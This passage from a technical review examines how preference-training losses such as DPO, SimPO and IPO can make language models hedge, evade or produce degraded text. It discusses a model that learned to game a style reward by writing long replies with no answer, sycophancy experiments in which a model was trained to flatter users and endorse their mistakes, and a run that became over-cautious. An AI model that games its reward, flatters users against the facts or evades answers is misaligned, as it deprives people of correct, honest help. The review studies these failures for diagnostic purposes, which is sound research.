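$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)+p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)+p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^{2}$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> comes from the model in training and *p*<sub>ref</sub> from the reference model. The penalty is zero when the total hasn't changed. Im and colleagues add it to length-normalised DPO and to SimPO, and call the results N-DPO and N-SimPO. Unlike SimPO, N-SimPO needs a reference model.

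N-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2's corrected win rate across three models. Dividing by length could explain part of that gain, but the penalty still added 0.7 to 1.9 points in a separate comparison where both versions divided by length. Adding the penalty to SimPO raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% and slightly lowered those of the other two models. The penalty also seemed to protect general abilities in some cases. Llama's average on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 3.3 points with DPO and rose by 3.0 with N-DPO, although OLMo's average fell by 4.8 points with N-SimPO, compared with 0.7 with SimPO. These are multiple-choice tests, which evaluators usually score by comparing the probabilities of fixed options. A model can't abstain on such a test, so the results don't measure evasion.

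The penalty doesn't protect direct answers from labels that favour hedging. Suppose raters chose the hedged reply in the invented pair, and training moves its average log-probability from −0.255 to −0.1 and the direct answer's from −0.7 to −1.0. The combined typical token probability stays at 1.27, so the penalty is practically zero. Yet the probability of the direct answer has fallen from 25% to 14%, and that of the hedged wording has risen from 0.6% to 14%. (The total can exceed 1 because typical token probabilities, unlike the probabilities of whole replies, don't have to add up to 1 or less.)

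### Explicit length penalties

R-DPO, one of the methods that Meng and colleagues compared with SimPO, keeps DPO's sums and adds a term for the difference in length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

If the chosen response is longer, the extra term is positive and the pair has less influence on training, since length alone might explain the preference. The pair has more influence if the chosen response is shorter. With α = 0.05, the invented pair starts with a weight of 0.71 if raters chose the direct answer and 0.29 if they chose the hedged one.

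In all four of Meng and colleagues' main settings, R-DPO's replies on AlpacaEval 2 were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's. Its corrected win rate was 0.5 to 2.3 points higher in three settings and 0.6 points lower in the fourth. Its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems was 3.3 to 5.9 points lower than DPO's in three settings. Shorter replies may leave out necessary steps, but the scores don't show whether this lowered the accuracy.

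The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so it can also favour evasion. Suppose a pair consists of a five-token refusal and a correct 200-token solution, again with α = 0.05. If raters chose the solution, the extra term is 9.75, the pair's starting weight is about 0.00006, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. If they chose the refusal, the starting weight is almost 1. A length penalty therefore suits data in which the evasive replies are long, but is a poor choice where they are short refusals.

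Gupta and colleagues' penalty works in the opposite direction. They argue that averaging leaves a shortcut, because a model can lower the average of a rejected response by ending it early. In offline training the rejected text is fixed, so the argument seems to apply mainly when a model's own replies become the next round's training data. They add a penalty for each response:

$$\lambda\, P(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\; L - |y|)$$

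*P* is the probability of ending the response where it does end, and *L* is a target length, set to the length of the longest response to the same prompt. Llama 3 8B reached a corrected win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with the full method, which also uses more than two responses per prompt. In the invented pair, however, the target would be 20 tokens, so only the two-token answer would be penalised, for stopping 18 tokens early, even if raters had chosen it.

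The table compares these losses on the invented pair at the start of training. The middle column shows the push on each token of the direct answer divided by the push on each token of the hedged reply. The last column shows how much more strongly the model learns from the pair if raters chose the direct answer than if they chose the hedged one.

| Loss | Push per token, direct ÷ hedged | Strength of learning, direct chosen ÷ hedged chosen |
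|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO, N-DPO | 10 | 1 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| SimPER | 6.4 | 1 |

Most of these differences disappear when both responses in a pair have the same length. Developers who worry about hedging can therefore do much to prevent it through the training data, whichever loss they use. They can include direct answers both with and without a full sentence around them, and hedged replies of both one line and a whole paragraph, so that length alone doesn't distinguish an answer from a hedge.

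## Setting the margin and deciding when to stop

Once a developer has chosen the pairs and the loss, four settings largely determine how much training changes the model. β and the target margin γ determine how wide a gap the model is trained to put between chosen and rejected responses. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the number of passes through the data determines how many updates there are. The model may give its best answers long before it reaches that gap, so the developer also needs a criterion other than the loss for deciding when to stop.

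### What β and the target margin do in SimPO

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, analysed why SimPO is hard to tune. Write Δ for the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's. SimPO then pushes to widen this gap with a strength of

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

The table gives this strength for γ = 0.

| Gap Δ | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
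| −0.5 (wrong order) | 1.46 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| +0.5 (right order) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

A larger β therefore strengthens the updates from pairs that the model orders wrongly and nearly eliminates those from pairs that it already orders well. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall scale of the updates, so the ratio between the rows matters most. A wrongly ordered pair counts 2.7 times as much as a well-ordered one at β = 2, and 148 times as much at β = 10.

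Wrongly ordered pairs include those with bad labels. If the model already favours a correct direct answer but a hurried rater picked the evasive one, the pair falls in the top row. A high β is therefore risky unless an audit has shown that the labels are sound.

The target gap per token is γ/β, so a γ of 1 sets a target of 0.5 at β = 2 but only 0.1 at β = 10. Fan and colleagues varied γ while tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On pairs with small initial gaps and β = 2, the win rate was 3.2% with γ = 6, 46.9% with γ = 3 and 49.5% with γ = 1. On pairs with large gaps and β = 10, it stayed between 30.2% and 31.5%. They conclude that γ has to suit the gaps already in the data, but β changed along with the data, so a γ of 6 set a target of 3 per token in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The results may only mean that a target of 3 per token is too large, since it makes a typical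 chosen token 20 times as likely as a rejected one.

Their own loss, ξ-DPO, replaces both settings with a single margin ξ on a ratio:

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Here *a<sub>w</sub>* and *a<sub>l</sub>* are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and *m* lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared shortfall of *m* below ξ, and pairs that have passed ξ add almost nothing to it. In the length example, the average was −0.7 for the two-token direct answer and −0.255 for the 20-token hedged reply, so *m* is −0.47 if raters chose the direct answer and +0.47 if they chose the hedge. With ξ = 0.35, training would push *m* up hard if they chose the direct answer and do almost nothing if they chose the hedge. With ξ = 0.9, it would push *m* up in both cases.

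The developer sets ξ by computing *m* for every pair with the starting model and taking a high percentile of the values. Fan and colleagues used the 95th percentile for two datasets labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for two labelled by a weaker one. ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate. On writing database queries, a task with an answer key, the two methods raised accuracy from 51.0% to 69.0% and 68.7%, so a margin loss doesn't have to reduce accuracy when the chosen responses are correct.

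Raising the margin from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile on one Llama 3 dataset cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model wrote repetitive text. Fan and colleagues attribute the different percentiles to strong reward models, which they say produce pairs with smaller gaps. Their measurements don't support this, since the 95th percentile of *m* was 0.35 and 0.28 in the supposedly low-gap datasets and 0.33 and 0.23 in the high-gap ones. A developer who adopts the method should try both percentiles and read the output.

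### A growing margin and a less likely answer

The margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely, as with the log-ratios of −1 and −6 in the DPO example. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Razin and colleagues and summarises two related findings. The gradients of the two responses are entangled, so an update that makes one response less likely often makes the other less likely too. Lowering the probability of a rejected response's tokens can also move probability towards tokens that the model already favoured.

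The lost probability may therefore go to a stock hedge. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Seven", the right answer, 30% of the time, "Nine" 30% of the time and "Based", which opens a vague paragraph, 40% of the time. Raters preferred "Seven" to "Nine". After training, the probabilities are 25%, 0.1% and 74.9%. The log-probability gap between the two answers has grown from 0 to 5.5, but the model now gives the right answer less often and hedges about three times out of four. No published experiment cited here has traced lost probability to hedges, so this is only an argument about what the loss permits.

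Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO's loss can reach its minimum without making either of the compared replies likely. For example, a prompt might have three possible replies, with one rater preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives all three replies the same probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the first two are equally likely. That is true when they share all the probability, but also when nearly all of it goes to the third reply, which no rater saw. Rafailov and colleagues also tuned a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. With each of three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

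A falling likelihood doesn't by itself indicate damage, though. The reference model has often had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so they are typical of what it writes. Any move away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of the responses typical of it. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and only later declined. Fan and colleagues treat falling rewards for both responses as a sign of weaker separation, but the earlier results suggest that a moderate fall can accompany improvement.

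### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

In the same 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared three losses. With *z* for the difference between DPO's two implicit rewards, they are

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \text{IPO: } (z-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-z)$$

DPO always pushes *z* higher, but more weakly as *z* grows. IPO pushes *z* toward exactly 1, even from above. SLiC stops pushing once *z* reaches 1.

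They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. A smaller β allows a larger divergence from the reference model, so each value amounts to a divergence budget. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset after one pass through the training data and at four earlier checkpoints.

For all three losses, the win rate rose with the divergence and then fell. With wide budgets, most models did best after only a quarter of the first pass, though the divergence kept growing after that. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model was less prone to this. IPO was the most resistant loss, with little or no decline at the largest size. A length penalty changed the curves but didn't remove the decline.

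Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula from the earlier work on reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the setting, and the curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, and a developer can't calculate the peak without first training past it.

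SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss provides no gradient once *z* reaches 1. Limiting the margin is evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation, at least when β is small. A *z* of 1 at β = 0.01 still requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 100.

### Better ranking and broken text

*ECHO*, published in October 2026, gives a more extreme example and an explanation of it. To choose each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called its final hidden state, which an output layer turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that preference training shifts the hidden states by nearly the same amount in the same direction at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. They call this shift the common-mode offset. It changes the scores of both responses almost equally, so it barely affects a loss that uses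 only the difference between those scores.

The offset can still change what the model writes, because it raises the scores of some tokens everywhere. Once it raises one token's score above those of the tokens the model would otherwise have picked, that token can dominate the output.

In their main experiment, they tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each with four responses ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The loss ranked responses by average log-probability per token, without a reference model or a target margin. After three passes, the tuned model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of its sampled texts were degenerate, mostly repetitions of "textt", a string that the original model almost never produced. On the rejected responses, 89% of the probability that training moved away from the original model's predictions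 went to this token. The chosen responses also became far less likely, with their log-probability per token falling by about 11.

Li and colleagues repeated this training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original amount of training. Twelve of them settled on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Two of the three that didn't collapse were trained for at most three times the original amount, and one of those already repeated "speed" in 39% of its samples.

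Several interventions suggest that the offset causes the collapse. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model made the same token dominate its output, while random shifts of equal size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed Llama model reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

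#### How far each loss pushes

Training pushes a pair only weakly once its scaled margin is large. Li and colleagues treat the push as effectively over at a scaled margin of 5, where it is about 1% as strong as at zero. They call the corresponding gap per token the loss's demand. For losses that use averages, the demand is (5 + γ)/β. For DPO, which uses sums, it is 5/(β|*y*|), where |*y*| is the length of the response. They compared losses on 15,700 pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the tuned model's reply to the starting model's.

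| Loss and starting model | Demand per token | Passes | Repetitive or nearly empty replies | Tuned reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama 2 7B | 42 | 3 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 42 | 3 | 99% | 26% |
| | 42 | 9 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B, all weights trained | 2.4 | 3 | 0.7% | 10% |
| | 2.4 | 9 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, official settings, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | 3 | 1.3% | 63% |
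| | 3.0 | 9 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 3 | 3% | 68% |
| | 0.3 | 9 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, which fits the conclusion from the maximum-entropy experiments that a reference model is not enough protection. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to its low demand, which comes from spreading the margin over responses that averaged 182 tokens. By the same formula, DPO on two-token answers would have a demand of 25 per token at β = 0.1. Nobody tested answers that short in these experiments, but the high figure is another reason to monitor them closely.

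A low demand doesn't guarantee good text either. Per-token ranking with β = 10 has a demand of only 0.5, but the output still degraded, into unrelated words rather than one repeated token. Llama 2's output degraded the same way after three passes of SimPO. Repetition counts barely detected this failure.

The most practical comparison started from the SimPO developers' own fine-tuned model and used their hyperparameters. After three passes over these pairs, which involve about three quarters as many examples as one pass over the official dataset, Skywork-Reward-V2 and a second reward model, ArmoRM, scored the tuned model's replies higher on 63% and 65% of prompts. After three times as much training, those figures fell to 34% and 33%. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept improving, from 62% before training to 67% and then 75%.

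In this case, the longer-trained model's text did not collapse onto a single token or become repetitive. But it was much less probable under the starting model. Its average log-probability per token fell from −1.35 to −3.86, which means the typical probability of a token fell from 26% to 2%. The nine passes reused the same pairs, so the run doesn't show that nine times as much fresh data would do equal harm.

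Across 17 of the runs on Llama 2, the rank correlation between held-out ranking accuracy and the share of preferred replies was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with the other. Ranking accuracy is therefore a bad basis for choosing between these runs. Many of them used different losses, so the correlation doesn't mean that every gain in ranking accuracy makes a given model worse.

The learning rate and the number of updates partly substitute for each other. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2, the model collapsed once the learning rates of all its updates added up to about 1.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. From two runs they predicted that a third, on a shorter schedule, would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. Doubling the learning rate should therefore lead to collapse in about half as many steps. The threshold is specific to that model, loss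 and dataset.

A model that repeats "textt" or strings unrelated words together is producing degraded text, not hedging. A grader would still record no scorable answer, so the answer rate would fall just as it would if the model had become evasive. Anyone who sees the rate fall has to read the replies to tell which has happened.

### Do margin losses make models confidently wrong?

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that margin losses push models away from hedging. They asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a typical token probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. For Mistral 7B, the count rose from 97 to 1,366.

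Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 2,378 to 4,133 for Mistral. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%, so the models had become less well calibrated. The paper's accuracy figures are less consistent. In its main comparison, tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but its breakdown by dataset implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. The other models show the same contradiction wherever the paper gives both sets of figures.

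Preference tuning is only one of the differences between a base model and its finished version, so it is better to compare the published stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The largest increase came with DPO, but errors also rose in the stages before and after it.

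Prompt format also matters more than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase to the models' weights, but taking away the chat format removed about half of it for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B.

#### The derivation

The theoretical argument starts from DPO's gradient. With Δ*r* for the difference between the two log-ratios,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta r} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta r) < 0$$

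This is correct, so the loss always falls as the margin grows. Huang and colleagues then consider facts that the model doesn't know, for which both responses start about equally unlikely. They conclude that training must drive the score gap between the two most likely first tokens to infinity, making the model certain of its answer.

That step doesn't follow, because the loss compares two particular responses, and the model can widen their margin just by making the rejected one less likely. In the example with "Seven", "Nine" and "Based", suppose that "Nine" falls to 0.1% and the other two share its lost probability equally. The log-probability gap between the two answers grows from 0 to 6.1, but the gap between the two most likely tokens shrinks from 0.29 to 0.20, and the vague opening, "Based", is still the most likely. The derivation also concerns the chosen responses in the training data,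 and doesn't explain why certainty about those should produce wrong answers to other questions.

#### The experiments

Huang and colleagues also did their own tuning, which better isolates the effect of preference training. One pass over 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs had small effects on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

| | Confident errors | Accuracy | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.907 |
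| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.796 |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.986 |

DPO added 26 confident errors across 22,267 questions, and SimPO added 72. SimPO also raised the entropy of the first token, meaning that the model became less certain about how to begin, although the theory predicts that both methods lower this entropy. In a separate set of DPO runs, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.05 increased confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701.

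Longer training did more harm. After eight passes of DPO, Mistral made 2,409 confident errors and its accuracy was 43.8%. After ten passes accuracy had fallen to 42.9%, but confident errors had also fallen, to 2,137, even though the gap between the top two tokens was still growing. For Qwen3 8B, that gap didn't run away at all. (For some of the passes in between, the paper gives different error counts in different places.)

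The proposed remedy stops widening a pair's scaled margin once it reaches a ceiling, which is lower where the reference model is less certain. With it, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, 35% fewer than after eight passes of DPO, and kept its accuracy at 47.6%. But a single pass of DPO gave the same accuracy and 1,630 confident errors, so stopping early would have given most of the benefit.

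These results are compatible with the evidence that preference labels can teach hedging, because the prompts asked for "only the entity name", which left little room for a caveat or a vague paragraph. When Huang and colleagues instead told Qwen3 8B to reply "I do not know" if uncertain, about three quarters of its confident errors disappeared, along with a third of its confident correct answers. The same instruction removed only 8% of Mistral's confident errors. A high token probability in a forced answer is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would abstain if allowed to. The experiments are reasonable evidence that long preference training can worsen calibration on short answers, but they don't show that margin losses must produce confident errors.

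### A stopping rule

The loss, the margin and the ranking accuracy can all improve while a model gets worse, so developers can't rely on any of them to decide when to stop. For the margin, Li and colleagues found that collapse began at gaps of 13 to 27 per token in one model and 44 to 59 in another. Their offset often identified the eventual runaway token well in advance, but they checked this only on finished runs. A better stopping rule is based on what the developer wants, which is correct answers in readable text.

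Before training, the developer sets aside some open-ended prompts and a set of questions that resemble the model's intended use and have an answer key. The questions should allow a free reply, because a format that forces an answer would hide any hedging. The developer then runs the starting model on everything to get a baseline for the answer rate, accuracy on the questions it answers, and overall accuracy.

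During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at least every eighth of the first pass through the data, since the best model may appear within the first quarter. A sensible upper limit on the interval is 50 to 100 steps, because in Li and colleagues' runs a single token typically came to dominate the output within 100 to 300 steps. The developer tests each checkpoint on the same questions, at the sampling temperature users will get.

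The table shows an invented SimPO run.

| Share of first pass | Ranking accuracy | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 96% | 62% | 59.5% |
| 1/4 | 64% | 95% | 65% | 61.8% |
| 1/2 | 69% | 88% | 66% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 74% | 67% | 49.6% |

Ranking accuracy and accuracy when answered are both highest at the last checkpoint, but it gets 12 fewer questions per hundred right than the checkpoint a quarter of the way through the pass. The rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy and stop training once two consecutive later checkpoints are clearly below it. If wrong answers are especially harmful, the developer can subtract a penalty for each one, but should set the penalty's size before seeing any results.

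Whether a drop is clear depends on how many questions changed grade. If 40 questions went from right to wrong between two checkpoints and 20 went from wrong to right, the net loss is 20. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √60, or 8. A loss more than twice that size, as this one is, is probably real.

The developer must also read a sample of a checkpoint's open-ended replies before accepting it. Fifty are enough to catch a common fault, because if a tenth of all replies are broken, the chance of seeing none in fifty is about 0.5%. Counting repetitions helps but misses strings of unrelated words, so the developer should also compute the probability the starting model assigns to the new text and look closely at any sharp drop. Vague or evasive replies should be marked separately from broken ones, because vague or evasive replies may call for different labels, while broken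 ones may call for a smaller margin, a lower learning rate or fewer training passes.

A judge's win rate can be used to choose between checkpoints with about equal accuracy. It shouldn't overrule accuracy, because the judge may favor hedging, as the raters do. The best of many checkpoints' lead is partly due to luck, so the report should give its accuracy on a second set of questions that weren't used to choose it.

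## Reported cases in which models stopped committing to answers

The best-measured case of a model that stopped answering comes from reinforcement learning with a hand-made reward rather than a preference loss. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer.

### A model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

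Their training method was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each question the model writes eight replies, a function scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average. The score combined three features:

$$r = \tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

In this formula, *c* is the number of citations in a reply, *l* the number of legal jargon terms and *w* the number of words. The tilde means each count is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. Nobody compared replies with each other, and correct answers received no higher reward than wrong ones.

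The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt required the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and a reply without that line counted as unanswered. The table gives the results on 320 questions that were not in the training data, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 288 (90.0%) | 35 (10.9%) |
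| Questions answered correctly | 160 (50.0%) | 23 (7.2%) |
| Accuracy when answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |

If the model had stayed 55.6% accurate on the questions it answered, the lower answer rate alone would have cut its overall accuracy to 6.1%, so missing answers can account for the whole loss. It is much less clear whether the model's legal ability changed. The trained model gave only 35 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy when it answers runs from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right. The untrained model also had little ability to lose, since it was barely more accurate than a coin toss.

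In one published example, about a consumer contract, the untrained model replied "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words, without citations or jargon, about what happens to a contract when one of its clauses is void, but it didn't answer the question.

### What their proposition proves

Sahoo and Shenk argue that never answering is the optimal response to such a reward, and name the result after Saul Goodman, a television lawyer. Their proposition assumes that a reply's citations, jargon and length don't depend on whether it contains an answer. It then compares a model π<sup>†</sup> that never answers with any model π whose replies have the same features on average:

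$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$$

It adds that never answering is strictly better than sometimes giving short answers with few of the rewarded features.

The inequality is true but uninformative. If the features are the same, so are the rewards, and the two sides are equal. A model that always answers would satisfy it too. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model answers, but that alone would not have produced the collapse, because the training also penalised divergence from the starting model. Under such a penalty, replies with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the starting model, so the optimal model would still answer 90% of the time.

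The claim of strict superiority depends on length, because it compares a bare "Answer: Yes" with a long essay that has no answer. This comparison drops the assumption that length and answering are unrelated. A long essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" would also score higher than the bare answer. The proposition therefore shows that the reward favours long replies and does not favour answering. Answers would disappear only if something also kept long replies from including them.

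### The token limit

The limit on reply length could explain the missing answers in this experiment. Replies could have at most 256 tokens in both training and testing, but the length reward kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. The average reply grew from 136 tokens at the fifth update to about 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. Because the answer had to come last, any reply that reached the limit first was cut off before giving one. Sahoo and Shenk raise this explanation and say they can't yet separate it from a learned preference against committing.

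The reward favours replies that run to the token limit. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 67 words, so each extra word earns roughly 0.0045. The words "Answer: Yes" count towards length, so the model gains almost nothing by leaving them out. It loses much more by stopping early, since a reply of 107 words earns about 0.39 less for length than one of 193. The model therefore had a clear incentive to keep writing but hardly any to avoid committing to an answer.

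On the 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between updates 15 and 45, when the model had hardly diverged from its starting point. Slightly longer replies could also explain this early drop if they pushed the last line past the length limit.

Sahoo and Shenk point out that running the trained model again with a larger limit would help settle the question. If the answers came back, the model had only been reaching the limit before it could answer. Their experiment also used one random seed and one set of reward weights, so the size of the effect could be quite different in another run.

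### The fixes they propose

Sahoo and Shenk suggest several changes to the reward but report no experiments with them. One is to add a correctness term, which is a weight multiplied by +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. With any positive weight, adding the right answer to a given text raises its reward. They conclude that the weight must exceed roughly 2 for a bare right answer to outscore the average reply late in training, because the bare answer scores about −1.1 on style and the average reply scored about 1.0.

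That calculation assumes that the model knows the right answer. When the untrained model answered, it was right 55.6% of the time, so committing to an answer would add an average of only 0.11 to its reward per unit of weight on the correctness term. The weight would have to be about 19 for bare answers to compete on average. On four of the 16 tasks, the untrained model's answers were wrong more often than right, so the correctness term would favor not answering.

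*KARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for factual questions, describes this failure under a reward with the same three values. Models rapidly abstained more while their accuracy fell, and they often ended up abstaining on every question. The paper traces this to early training, when many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. After GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, each abstention scores +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. With no right answer in the group to learn from, training favours abstention. Under a simpler, binary reward, abstention almost vanished and accuracy rose, but the models gave many wrong answers.

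Sahoo and Shenk also propose a penalty of at least 0.5 for replies without an answer. It needs no answer key and would encourage the model to answer before it reaches the token limit, but it rewards a guess as much as a right answer. Even with the penalty, a bare answer would score about 1.6 less than a typical long reply without an answer, and about 2.1 less than one that includes an answer. Asking for the answer first and capping the length reward at a length below the token limit are simpler changes that address the limit directly, and they seem the most likely to work in this set-up.

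### One person's experiments with sycophancy

One person's series of blog posts on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts, comes closer to testing preference losses. In *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering replies, many of which endorsed a user's mistake. The author then tried to reverse the effect with 3,074 preference pairs that favored an honest reply over a sycophantic one. Later posts used the same pairs for SimPO, IPO and GRPO. A 72-billion-parameter model judged the results.

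| Model | Sycophancy score | Accuracy without user pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.256 | 0.616 |
| After sycophancy training | 0.467 | 0.485 |
| Then DPO | 0.268 | 0.577 |
| Then SimPO | 0.176 | 0.558 |
| Then IPO | 0.281 | 0.466 |
| Then GRPO | 0.169 | 0.531 |

*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* describes tuning the learning rate for its SimPO run. At 10<sup>−6</sup> the model learned nothing, and at 10<sup>−5</sup> the reward margin rose past 12 long after the model had ranked every training pair correctly. The final run used a rate in between, and its margin settled around 9.5. This isn't comparable to DPO's peak margin of 7.13 because the two losses scale their rewards differently.

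The author gives no hedging rate for SimPO. In the factual examples quoted, the SimPO model corrects the user plainly. When a user suggested that "hogline" and "button" were terms from ice hockey, it replied that they belong to curling. When challenged, it gave up 10.4% of its correct answers, compared with 25.9% for the original model. It was less accurate than the original model but more accurate than the sycophantic model from which SimPO training started. These results aren't evidence that SimPO makes a model hedge, and they weakly suggest the opposite.

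IPO lowered accuracy from 0.485 to 0.466. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* reports that the margin reached 35, against a target of 5, while the log-probability of the chosen replies fell from −154 to −256. This looks like over-optimisation, but the paper reports no accompanying rise in hedging.

*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* describes a GRPO run that trained a language model against a reward model fitted to preference pairs. The resulting model hedged in 18.4% of cases, which the paper describes as a new failure, over-caution. This was the highest rate of any model in the series, but the paper doesn't report the other models' rates. Accuracy was 8.5 points below the original model's. Hedging could explain the whole gap if the judge marked hedged answers as wrong, but the paper doesn't report how many hedged answers were right. The model was more accurate than the one the GRPO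 run started from, which was not the original model.

A developer can easily miss such a change, as the same run shows. During training, the author estimated the effect of user pressure from the model's probabilities for a single answer token and got about 0.26. In the final test, which used full written replies, the effect was 0.027.

In a further post, *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, the author kept DPO and its settings but changed the labels. The 72-billion-parameter model rewrote sycophantic replies according to seven rules, one of which forbids deliberately vague answers. Sycophancy fell to 0.166. But when a user wrongly suggested that lychee flesh is pink, the tuned model called it "white or pale pink". Under the grading rules of Haas and colleagues, a list of candidates like this would count as no attempt. This is only one reply, and the author presents it as a success.

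These results all come from one person's work on one model, and some figures differ between posts. For example, the sycophantic model's score is 0.467 in most posts and 0.447 in the last.

### A single evasive reply from a SimPO model

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply from a SimPO model that looks like evasion. The paper compares SimPO with its own method, RMiPO, which adjusts SimPO's target margin for each preference pair. One prompt asked the models to revise a writing task to cover more cultures and political views. The RMiPO model wrote a revised task. The SimPO model, tuned from the same Mistral 7B base, wrote that the "resulting written piece should strive to accurately represent and explore multiple perspectives". It described the result without producing it, and used no hedge words.

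This is weak evidence because the researchers picked the example to illustrate their method's advantage and don't show what the model wrote before SimPO. The prompt is also confusing because it refers to a missing "given prompt". GPT-4o-mini, quoted for reference, replied with seven general recommendations and no revised task either.

The SimPO models' benchmark scores don't show a general loss of ability. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, SimPO scored 4.9 points below DPO with Mistral and 2.5 points below it with Llama 3. But SimPO's average over six benchmarks was higher than DPO's, by 1.0 points with Mistral and 0.2 points with Llama 3.

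Liao and colleagues also offer a reason to expect stock replies from losses without a reference model. By Bayes' rule,

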